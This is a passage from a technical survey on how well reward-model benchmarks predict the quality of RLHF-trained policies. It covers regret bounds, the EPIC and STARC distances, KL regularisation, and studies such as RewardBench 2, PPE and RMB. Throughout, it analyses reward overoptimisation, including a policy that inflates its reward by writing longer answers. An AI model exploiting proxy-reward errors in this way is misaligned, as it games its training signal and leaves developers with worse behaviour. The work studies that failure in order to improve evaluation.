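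Scores near the ceiling also separate reward models poorly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports RewardBench scores of 94.3% for an older 27-billion-parameter model and 93.4% for a newer 4-billion-parameter model. On RM-Bench, the older model scores 67.6% and the newer one 81.6%. Someone choosing by RewardBench would have picked the older model, even though style misleads it more easily.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as close to saturation and RM-Bench as an effective alternative, though it still reports both. It also argues that RewardBench favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. Other successors include RewardBench 2, PPE and RMB, which were designed with more attention to what happens when a reward model is used. RM-Bench may soon stop being a hard test, because the Skywork model that scores 97.8% on RewardBench also scores 96.0% on RM-Bench. The same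 model scores 86.5% on RewardBench 2.

### Ninety per cent accuracy and the worst response

Suppose a policy can give 20 different responses to a prompt, with gold scores from 1 (worst) to 20 (best). A reward model ranks them correctly, except that it puts the worst response first. Of the 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, it gets wrong only the 19 that include the worst response, so its ranking accuracy is 171/190, or 90%.

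If best-of-20 considers each response once, it always returns the worst one. With a smaller n, best-of-n returns the worst response whenever the sample includes it, which happens with probability n/20 if the n responses are different and drawn at random. Averaged over all such draws, the gold score of the selected response is 1 + n(20 − n)/(n + 1).

| n | Chance of returning the worst response | Average gold score | Average with a perfect ranking |
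|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 10% | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 50% | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 20 | 100% | 1.0 | 20.0 |

Gold reward rises until n = 4 and then falls, while the proxy score of the selected response keeps rising, which is a small example of overoptimisation. Ranking accuracy corresponds to the row for n = 2, because a pairwise test also has the reward model choose between two random responses. The 90% correctly predicts how often best-of-2 returns the better response, but it is much less informative about best-of-20.

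Accuracy weights all ranking errors equally. If the reward model had instead put the best response last and ranked the others perfectly, it would also have made 19 errors and scored 90%, but best-of-20 would have returned the second-best response, with a gold score of 19 instead of 1. A reward model with low accuracy can also select well. If it puts the best response first and reverses the order of the others, its accuracy is 10%, but best-of-20 still returns the best response.

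Limiting the number of errors gives a small guarantee. If the reward model misjudges at most e pairs, the top-scored response is at worst the (e + 1)-th best, because the k-th best can come first only if the model misjudges its comparisons with all k − 1 better responses. The worst of N responses can come first only if the model makes at least N − 1 errors among the N(N − 1)/2 pairs, an error rate of 2/N. That is 10% for 20 responses and 0.2% for 1,000, so the accuracy needed to rule out this outcome rises quickly with the number of responses. An error rate of 2.2%, the best RewardBench result above, would allow the worst of about 90 responses to come first. This is a worst case, and real errors may well be more evenly spread, but a tester cannot tell from accuracy alone whether they are.

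Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The Schrödinger's cat answers that scored 4.48 and 4.47 count as a full success, although the Bradley–Terry formula turns a gap of 0.01 into a 50.2% chance that the first is better. Best-of-n ignores gaps as well, so for that use nothing is lost. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best possible policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

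where π_ref is the reference policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the reference policy gives a good response and a bad one half the time each, and that β = 1. If the good response scores 0.1 more, the optimised policy gives it 52.5% of the time. If it scores 5 more, the figure is 99.3%. Both reward models have perfect accuracy. When the order is wrong, the same gaps produce the bad response 52.5% and 99.3% of the time, and both count as one error.

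A third limitation is that an accuracy figure applies only to the kind of comparison in the test. *Skill-RM* (2026) tested two sizes of the same generative reward model. The 27-billion-parameter version did better on RM-Bench (91.5% against 84.2%), but the 122-billion-parameter one did better on JudgeBench, another set of difficult comparisons (85.2% against 82.1%). During optimisation, the policy also changes the distribution of outputs being compared, which is why Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, consider a test set an unsatisfactory way to evaluate a learned reward.

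### Distances that limit regret

Theorists want a measure of the difference between proxy and gold reward that limits policy regret, so that a small enough difference guarantees a good policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that the average squared difference between the two scores fails in both directions. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 makes the difference enormous but leaves the order of all policies unchanged, while multiplying a tiny reward by −1 reverses the order but barely changes the numbers.

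Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance between reward functions called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It was designed for reinforcement learning in general, where an agent takes actions that move it from state to state. They argued for comparing rewards directly on practical grounds. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. Training a policy reveals no problem as long as the agent can reach A. If A becomes unavailable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome.

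EPIC takes two steps. The first removes differences that cannot affect the optimal policy. One such difference is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future reward. Over a whole sequence of moves, the added terms cancel except at the start and end. To remove them, EPIC replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for action a with

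R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are independent random states and actions. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

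If a language model's whole response counts as one action and nothing follows it, then γ = 0 and the first step subtracts the prompt's average score from each score. This removes the constant for each prompt that comparisons can't determine, and the correlation removes differences in scale.

In the 20-response example, let the proxy scores equal the gold scores, except that the worst response gets 21. If all responses are equally likely in the coverage distribution, the correlation is 0.71 and the EPIC distance is 0.38. Gleave and colleagues prove that the gold reward lost by optimising the proxy is at most

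16 × K × ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the gold reward. The constant K measures coverage. It must be at least as large as the ratio between how often either optimal policy takes a step and how often that step occurs in the coverage distribution. Here each optimal policy always gives one response, which has a probability of 1/20 in the coverage distribution, so K is 20. With gold scores centred on zero, their root-mean-square size is 5.77, and the limit is 16 × 20 × 5.77 × 0.38, or about 700. The actual loss is 19, which is also the most that anyone could lose. For the theorem to guarantee a loss below 1, the correlation would have to exceed 0.999999.

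Skalse and colleagues criticise the theorem for a different reason. The size of a reward function can be large even when the best and worst policies differ only slightly, so a limit relative to that size may allow the whole difference to be lost. Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). To calculate one, they remove all differences that leave the order of policies unchanged, divide each reward by its size and measure the distance between the results. If the proxy rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

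J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (J_max − J_min) × STARC distance,

where J is average gold reward and U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a limit in the other direction: some pair of policies always has a loss of at least another positive constant times the same two factors. The STARC distance is therefore zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order.

Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can have such a lower limit in every environment, because actions might have no effect, which would make all policies equally good. STARC avoids this objection because each distance applies to one particular environment. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a STARC distance using the same norm.

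### Why these distances are hard to use for language models

The environments in that test had 32 states and 4 actions. Pan and colleagues count the states of a language model as |V|^H, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H is the response length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a response length of 200, that is 10^1000 states. The time needed to calculate a STARC distance exactly grows as a power of the number of states and actions, so the exact calculation is infeasible for a language model.

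The constant U is also a problem because it grows with the square root of the number of possible responses. Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, half with a gold score of 1 and half with −1. The proxy is identical except that it gives one bad response a score of 1.01. Dividing each list of scores by its Euclidean length puts the two lists about 0.002 apart, on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. Yet the policy that maximises the proxy always gives that bad response, so its regret is 1, the maximum. For the inequality to hold, U must therefore be at least about 500.

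Using the largest error on any single response, instead of an overall distance, avoids this growth. *PoEM* (2026), a method for predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning from existing policies, notes that if two rewards differ by at most ε on every response, each policy's value also differs by at most ε between them. Optimising the proxy instead of the true reward then loses at most 2ε. But a finite sample cannot establish the largest error over 10^1000 responses without strong assumptions about how the reward model behaves on the responses not sampled.

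In practice, researchers estimate EPIC and STARC distances from samples, which creates further problems. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) observes that EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. For text, a uniform coverage distribution would consist almost entirely of gibberish. Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between a reward and an equivalent version of it in a simulated robot-arm task. The true distance was 0, but their estimate was 0.90 because sampling noise always adds to the total. The estimate for the exact opposite reward was 1.71, and the estimates put four test rewards in the expected order. The method may therefore still help to rank reward models when its estimates are too inaccurate for the theorem to guarantee anything.

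Any such comparison also needs gold scores for the sampled responses. Because EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, a substitute for the gold reward can be used if its distance from the gold reward has been bounded. If that distance has been shown to be at most 0.05, a reward model's distance from the gold reward is at most 0.05 more than its distance from the substitute.

### What a low average error guarantees

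Average error on a test set is much easier to measure than any of these distances. Let D(y) be the probability of response y in the test distribution, and let ε be the average absolute difference between proxy and gold scores under D. The argument for a guarantee has three steps.

1. Suppose that no response is more than K times as likely under a policy as under D. The policy's average error is then at most Kε, so its average proxy reward and average gold reward differ by at most Kε.
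2. Apply this to the policy that is best by the gold reward. Its proxy reward is at most Kε below its gold reward. The policy that is best by the proxy has at least as much proxy reward.
3. Apply step 1 again to the policy that is best by the proxy. Its gold reward is at most Kε below its proxy reward.

The loss from optimising the proxy is therefore at most 2Kε. If D gives every possible response a positive probability, K is finite and a low enough error guarantees low regret. How low the error must be depends on the probability D gives the rarest response.

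A small example shows how demanding this is. A policy has three possible responses to a prompt, and the reward model is exact on two of them:

| Response | Probability in the test | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary | 49% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bad | 1% | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The average error is 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012, and the ranking accuracy on random pairs of different responses is 96%. The policy that maximises the proxy always gives the bad response, so its regret is 1. This is consistent with the guarantee, because K is 100 and the limit on regret is 2.4.

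For the bad response to win, the reward model's errors on the good and bad responses must add up to at least 1. This raises the average error least when all of the error is on the bad response, where it adds 0.01. An average error below 0.01 would therefore rule this outcome out. If the bad response had a probability of one in a million, the average error would have to be below one in a million to rule it out. If the bad response never appeared in the test, the reward model could have zero error and perfect accuracy, and its optimised policy could still have the maximum regret. So no level of average error, such as 1%, is safe for every test distribution.

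Best-of-n has a more useful guarantee when the test responses come from the reference policy. Best-of-n selection can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under that policy, so K is at most n. The gold reward is then at most 2nε lower than if the gold reward had been used to choose among the same n responses. In the three-response example, this limits the loss to 0.38 for best-of-16. For best-of-100, the limit is 2.4, which is too large to guarantee anything, and the bad response is chosen 63% of the time.

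### What KL regularisation changes

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty keeps K finite in a similar way. The formula for the best policy under the penalty implies that no response can be more than exp((r_max − r_min)/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest proxy scores. Without the penalty, there is no such limit. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) notes that the best policy without the penalty is deterministic, and that the ratio between it and another policy of almost equal value can be infinite.

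The KL penalty also reduces what a test has to cover. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) distinguishes global coverage, which includes every policy, from local coverage, which includes only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. The local coverage constant is never larger than the global one. A tester who uses responses from the reference policy can therefore leave out text that no nearby policy would generate.

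How much protection this gives depends on β. If the reference policy has the same probabilities as the test in the three-response example, the best policies under the penalty are as follows.

| β | Share of bad responses | Average gold score | Average if the proxy were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1.0% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 52.2% | 0.48 | 1.00 |
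| 0.02 | 99.8% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 1 the fault in the reward model has little effect, but the policy barely improves. At β = 0.1 the policy is better than the reference policy, although one response in eight is bad. At smaller values of β, where the penalty is weaker, the policy is worse than the reference policy. The reward model's average error on the reference policy's responses is 0.012 in every row, so a developer could not tell from that number alone which values of β are safe.

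*PoEM* shows a stronger result when the error is at most ε on every response. The KL divergence between the policy trained on the proxy and the ideal policy is then at most ε²/(2β²). The loss in the training objective, which is gold reward minus the KL penalty, is β times this divergence, or at most ε²/(2β), so halving ε cuts this limit to a quarter. With a large β, the ideal policy stays close to the reference policy, so a small loss doesn't mean that the responses are good.

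*PoEM* finds that when the errors are small, the divergence depends mainly on how much the errors vary across the trained policy's responses to the same prompt. A test on other responses estimates this variation well only if those responses resemble the trained policy's. A few large errors on rare responses can dominate the result while barely changing the test average, as the bad response does here.

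*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a method for choosing which responses to label. It bounds the loss in terms of the variance of the reward model's error on the sampled responses and a factor for how well those responses cover a path of policies. The path runs from the policy trained on the proxy to the one that training on the gold reward would produce. Responses from the reference policy alone may cover this path badly, so the method chooses a sampling distribution that minimises an upper bound on the loss. The gold reward is unknown, so one end of the path is too. The method therefore assumes a set of possible rewards and covers the worst case among them, and its guarantee depends on the true reward being in that set.

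## Does ranking accuracy predict the optimised policy?

In the worst case, a reward model with high ranking accuracy can still lead to the worst possible policy. But accuracy may be a useful guide if real reward models make milder errors. Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing the accuracy of ten reward models with the policies produced by optimising against them.

### Ninety comparisons from ten reward models

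All ten reward models started from the same language model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct, and learned from a pool of about 112,000 comparisons. To make them differ, the team flipped a different share of the training labels for each one, marking the rejected response as preferred. Labels flipped at a lower share were also flipped at every higher share, so the training sets with 5% and 15% flipped labels differ on 10% of the comparisons.

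Each of the ten reward models then served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 proxy–gold pairs. These pairs require only ten optimised policies for each optimisation method, because all ten reward models can score every policy. The 90 results are therefore not independent.

The policy was also Llama-3-Instruct. The team optimised it by best-of-n (n = 1,280, a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats) and by PPO without a KL penalty. They used the same 2,733 distinct RewardBench prompts to measure accuracy and to optimise the policy.

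The outcome measure is the normalised drop ratio:

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀)).

J is average gold reward, π₀ is the reference policy, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π\* is the policy optimised in the same way against the gold reward. If J is 0.2 for π₀, 1.7 for π and 2.2 for π\*, the ratio is (1.7 − 0.2) / (2.2 − 0.2) = 0.75, so optimising against the proxy achieved three quarters of the available gain. A ratio of 0 means no improvement on the reference policy, and a negative ratio means the policy got worse. Despite its name, the ratio rises as the loss shrinks, unlike policy regret.

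| Agreement between accuracy and the drop ratio | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. The Kendall correlation, τ, is easier to use in a decision because, if there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that both measures rank in the same order. The case with higher accuracy also had the higher drop ratio in about 83% of pairs under best-of-n and about 73% under PPO. Based on the squared Pearson correlations, a linear fit on accuracy explains 57% of the variation in outcomes for best-of-n and 41% for PPO.

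The mean reciprocal rank measures how well a developer would do by always choosing the most accurate reward model. The score is 1 if that model gives the best policy, 1/2 if the second best, 1/3 if the third best and so on, averaged over the ten choices of gold reward. Under PPO it is 0.517, which is better than the 0.31 expected from picking one of the nine proxies at random, but far from dependable.

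Accuracy is clearly informative, but reward models of similar accuracy often led to policies with quite different losses. The design may also make accuracy look more predictive than it is, because the reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they had learned from. In two further best-of-n experiments, Wen and colleagues varied the size of the underlying model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the amount of training data. The correlation was significantly lower when only the data varied. They suggest this was because those reward models were too similar in accuracy. Developers choosing among several good reward models often face similarly small differences.

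They also tested whether the RewardBench accuracy of existing open reward models predicted the quality of best-of-32 answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts. GPT-4o graded the answers. Answer quality again rose with accuracy, but it differed considerably between reward models of similar accuracy.

### How the test set changes the correlation

Taking test responses from the policy that the developer will optimise did not reliably make accuracy a better predictor. When the responses came from Llama-3-Instruct, the policy being optimised, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.644 with the outcome of best-of-n, the lowest of the four response sources tested. For PPO, the correlation was 0.648, the highest of the four. RewardBench's original responses, which came from many models, gave a higher correlation for best-of-n than any of the four.

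The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues sorted many responses to each prompt by gold score, divided the ranking into bands, and built test sets that took the preferred response from one band and the rejected response from another. Accuracy best predicted the best-of-n outcome when the preferred response was of middling rank and the rejected one was low, and the PPO outcome when the preferred response ranked high and the rejected one was middling. They attribute this to PPO optimising more aggressively and moving the policy towards responses of high gold rank, which makes disagreements near the top of the ranking more damaging. This explanation is plausible but untested, and best-of-1,280 also applies strong selection.

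Under best-of-n, test prompts also need to resemble the prompts used in optimisation. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with outcomes on mathematics prompts, while the correlation for accuracy on other categories was at most 0.343. Under PPO, however, mathematics accuracy had a correlation of only 0.145 with mathematics outcomes, less than the 0.313 for accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suspect that different types of prompts influence one another during PPO because they all change the same weights.

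GPT-4o then paraphrased a growing share of the test prompts, while the optimisation prompts stayed the same. This made little difference to the correlation for best-of-n, but for PPO the correlation fell steadily as the share of paraphrased prompts rose.

Collecting more responses to each prompt also improves the test. Five responses to one prompt form ten pairs, so ten responses split evenly between two prompts give twenty pairs, compared with only five pairs when split evenly among five prompts. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the drop ratio for several metrics. The ± figures give the spread over 64 resampled test sets.

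| Metric | Responses per prompt | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Gain from best-of-5 | 5 | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| ξ rank correlation | 5 | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Expected calibration error | 5 | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

The ξ correlation sorts the responses by gold score and adds up the jumps in proxy rank between neighbours, so it is high when the proxy rank changes smoothly. It did best on average, but apart from calibration error, the metrics differ by no more than their spread. Extra responses more clearly improved stability, reducing the spread of accuracy by more than half.

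Extra responses per prompt also require more labelling. When the team fixed the number of noisy pairwise judgments, extra responses still helped with best-of-n, though the benefit shrank quickly. They gave no significant advantage for PPO.

Expected calibration error measures the difference between the confidence implied by a reward model's score gaps and how often the model is right. It had almost no relation to the optimised policy's performance, although in Shum and colleagues' software-engineering case the better-calibrated reward model was also the one that trained the policy well.

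### What pure noise would predict

Regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise, implies how strongly accuracy should predict the outcome. Gold reward rises by a fixed share of any gain in proxy reward. This share is σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²), where σ_r² is the variance of the gold scores and σ² is the variance of the noise.

Accuracy depends on the same two variances. For two random responses to a prompt, consider the difference between their gold scores and the difference between their proxy scores. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. Both are normal with mean zero, and the correlation between them is ρ = σ_r / √(σ_r² + σ²). The standard formula for the chance that two such variables share a sign gives

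accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Solving for ρ gives ρ = sin(π(accuracy − ½)). The retained share is ρ², so

retained share = sin²(π(accuracy − ½)).

Wen and colleagues express accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but the integral has this closed form.

Under the same assumptions, the normalised drop ratio has a different value, which for best-of-n selection is ρ for any n. Selecting on the gold reward raises the gold score by some number of standard deviations, m. Selecting on the proxy raises the proxy score by m of its own standard deviations, but raises the gold score by only ρm standard deviations.

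| Accuracy | Drop ratio for best-of-n (ρ) | Retained share of proxy gain (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

If a reward model's errors were purely random, a developer would only need to know its accuracy. Two reward models with 80% accuracy would lead to equally good policies, and one with 90% accuracy would already produce 95% of the possible gain, so improving accuracy from 90% to 95% would hardly matter.

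Not all the measured results followed this pattern. When Wen and colleagues plotted the retained share against accuracy for best-of-n, some points fell well away from the expected curve. The team normalised the scores before estimating the share. If this gave the proxy and gold scores equal variance, the share should be compared with ρ instead of ρ², so a small departure from the curve may mean little.

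The shape of the gold-reward curves is stronger evidence. When the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger, which fits the noise model. When it was trained on labels with 15% flipped, gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, although some proxy–gold pairs in the two groups had similar accuracy. Independent normal noise cannot cause such a fall, so these proxies must have had another kind of error, concentrated among the responses they scored highly.

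Another check is to swap the proxy and gold reward models in a pair. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs that both models put in the same order, so swapping them doesn't change it. Under the noise model, the drop ratio for best-of-n wouldn't change either. In the experiment, swapping left accuracy the same but changed the drop ratios, so accuracy alone could not predict both drop ratios in a pair where they differed. PPO produced more extreme values than best-of-n.

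### Two benchmarks built for later performance

Wen and colleagues used a reward model as the gold reward, which made ninety comparisons feasible. Other teams have checked benchmarks against outcomes closer to real use.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) designed their test, *RMB*, to match best-of-n more closely. They collected about 3,200 prompts from real users, covering 37 situations that call for a helpful answer and 12 that call for a harmless one. Fourteen language models wrote responses. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed the features of a good answer, then scored each response on a five-point scale. The team formed over 18,000 pairs from responses with different scores, excluding pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more as too easy. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness.

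The benchmark also contains lists, each with one winning response and at least two worse ones. Best-of-n accuracy is the share of lists on which a reward model ranks the winner above every other response, the same all-or-nothing rule as in RewardBench 2. It can distinguish models with similar pairwise accuracy. On harmlessness, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro (a general language model acting as judge) had pairwise accuracies of 66.3% and 66.1%, but best-of-n accuracies of 49.7% and 29.9%. This is probably because Gemini's errors were spread over more lists.

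To validate RMB, Zhou and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of n responses on other alignment benchmarks. RMB scores predicted the quality of the selected responses better than RewardBench scores did, and best-of-n accuracy predicted it better than pairwise accuracy did. This supports using best-of-n accuracy when the reward model will choose among finished responses. Best-of-n was the only form of optimisation they tested, so the result doesn't extend to reinforcement learning.

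PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) comes closer to the question developers care about. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model with each of several reward models and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The gold reward was therefore ordinary users' votes on the finished policies.

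PPE has two parts. One contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 strong models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, drawn from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. For each of these prompts, one of four models wrote 32 responses. The team discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, because choosing among those responses makes little difference. The models made all the errors unprompted, whereas some benchmarks insert mistakes deliberately.

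Frick and colleagues compute twelve metrics from these data. On the votes, they measure ordinary accuracy, but also whether the reward model would put the 20 models in the same overall order as the voters did. On the checkable prompts, they let the reward model choose among K responses for every K from 1 to 32 and record how often the choice is correct. Three numbers summarise the resulting curve:

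- the highest point on the curve
- the value at K = 32
- the chance, averaged over all K, that the reward model picks a wrong answer when a correct one was available.

If the value at K = 32 is below the highest point, choosing from more answers has made the selected answers worse, which is overoptimisation on a small scale. This happened with many reward models on the programming prompts. Several also did worse than chance when choosing between a correct and an incorrect program, including InternLM2-7B-Reward, which chose correctly 44% of the time.

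Among the top reward models in the fine-tuning experiment, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that voters rated lower. Frick and colleagues attribute this to reward models having improved so much that the older test no longer ranks the best of them usefully.

### RewardBench 2 and the effect of lineage

Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these checks for RewardBench 2, testing 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling and 17 with PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas. About 70% are questions from real users that had not appeared in public datasets, so a reward model cannot score well on those by having seen them in training.

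| Area | Prompts | What separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some natural and some requested |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Whether the response obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Whether the final answer is correct |
| Safety | 450 | Whether the response properly refuses or complies |
| Focus | 495 | Whether the response answers the actual question |
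| Ties | 102 | Several answers are equally right, such as colours of the rainbow |

On the Ties prompts, the reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" as a colour of the rainbow would push a policy towards always answering "red", even though both are equally correct.

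For the best-of-n check, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available language model, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. Each reward model then selected the response it scored highest. The Pearson correlation between the average score on RewardBench 2 and the average score of the selected responses was 0.87. Scores on RewardBench 2's factuality prompts were the most predictive, and scores on its mathematics prompts predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well.

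That correlation depends partly on the choice of policy. The team also tried stronger language models as the source of responses, but more of their sixteen responses were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. Results on different tests then no longer correlated even with each other, so the team chose the weaker model, which gave a clearer signal. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a policy whose responses differ enough in correctness for the reward model's choice to matter.

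The results with PPO were very different. The starting policy was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Malik and colleagues trained it separately with each of 17 reward models and recorded the best checkpoint from each run.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained with Tulu data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
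| The same, but with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on other data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models in the last row have the highest benchmark scores and the best results under best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy under PPO. The one with the top benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by 0.4 points, while a Tulu-based reward model that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1.

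Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, meaning the sequence of models from which a reward model or policy was trained. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, so the mismatch arises from later training alone. One of the three Llama-based reward models learned from the same preference data as most of the Tulu-based ones. It reached 56.4, compared with about 60 for those models, so different data cannot explain the whole gap. The gap remained when the team repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty. They don't establish why a shared lineage helps. They found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives, but it is unclear how this would produce such a large difference.

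How well the benchmark seems to predict PPO depends heavily on which reward models are included. The published scores for all 17 give a Pearson correlation of 0.72. Excluding the three that the team deliberately trained on flipped labels changes it to −0.72. For best-of-16, excluding them lowers the correlation less, from 0.92 to 0.66. Among the nine reward models in the first row of the table, the correlation is 0.72 for best-of-16 and −0.26 for PPO.

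The original RewardBench does no better, with a correlation of −0.81 with the PPO results when the three deliberately bad reward models are excluded. Frick and colleagues also found a negative relation, using a different method. Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern with RM-Bench and PPE, and concluded that no general accuracy benchmark can capture whether a reward model suits a particular policy. They advise developers who use PPO to take the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

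Even the benchmarks that their designers have checked against later performance can disagree about individual reward models. Two models from the developer Skywork appear on all three:

| Reward model | PPE, checkable prompts | RMB | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 60.2% | 75.8% |

The smaller model scores higher than the larger one on PPE and RMB but lower on RewardBench 2. Each benchmark may well predict performance on average across many reward models, but that isn't enough to choose between two particular models.

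### Evidence from training runs

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that NVIDIA relied mainly on RewardBench to select a reward model while building a family of reasoning models. Reward models with low scores usually produced poorly aligned policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't always produce the best policy.

To study the choice more closely, they trained reward models of four sizes on the same 82,000 comparisons and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0% for the 7-billion-parameter reward model through 93.2% and 93.6% to 95.2% for the 72-billion-parameter one. If the errors were pure noise and RewardBench pairs were typical of the policy's responses, the formula above would give drop ratios of 0.97 for the smallest and 0.99 for the largest under best-of-n, so the choice between them would hardly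 matter.

In practice, the choice of reward model mattered a good deal. The team evaluated the policies on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests graded by a language model, with and without a style adjustment that removes the advantage of longer and more elaborate answers. The largest reward model gave the best policy after the adjustment. The policy trained with the smallest scored substantially lower once the adjustment was applied, and it had raised its reward during training by writing longer answers. The policy trained with the largest reward model also scored about 3 points higher on a mathematics competition test.

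RewardBench and the final results agree on the best of these four reward models, so this experiment alone does not show a failure of prediction. However, the size of the differences in RewardBench scores is a poor guide to the size of the differences in the final results. Wang and colleagues suspect that above about 90%, further gains on RewardBench matter little, and that specific weaknesses, such as a preference for longer responses, determine the final results.

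*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reports much stronger correlations for PPO. It introduces MRMBench, which scores a reward model separately on several dimensions of preference. The experiment used ten reward models, made by training each of two Llama models on five amounts of data between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons. After PPO, the correlation between the benchmark score and the policy's win rate against a fixed baseline exceeded 0.8 on every dimension.

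Scoring each dimension separately may be part of the reason. The choice of reward models probably matters as well. The ten models varied in size and, by a factor of eight, in training data, so they should differ widely in quality, and all of them belonged to the same family as the baseline policy. The RewardBench 2 results show how much both conditions can raise a correlation. With ten data points, a correlation of 0.8 is also imprecise, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95.

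### Why best-of-n is easier to predict

Best-of-n selects from responses that the reference policy can already generate, so a test on similar responses covers most of the comparisons the reward model will make. PPO, however, moves the policy towards responses that such a test may not contain.

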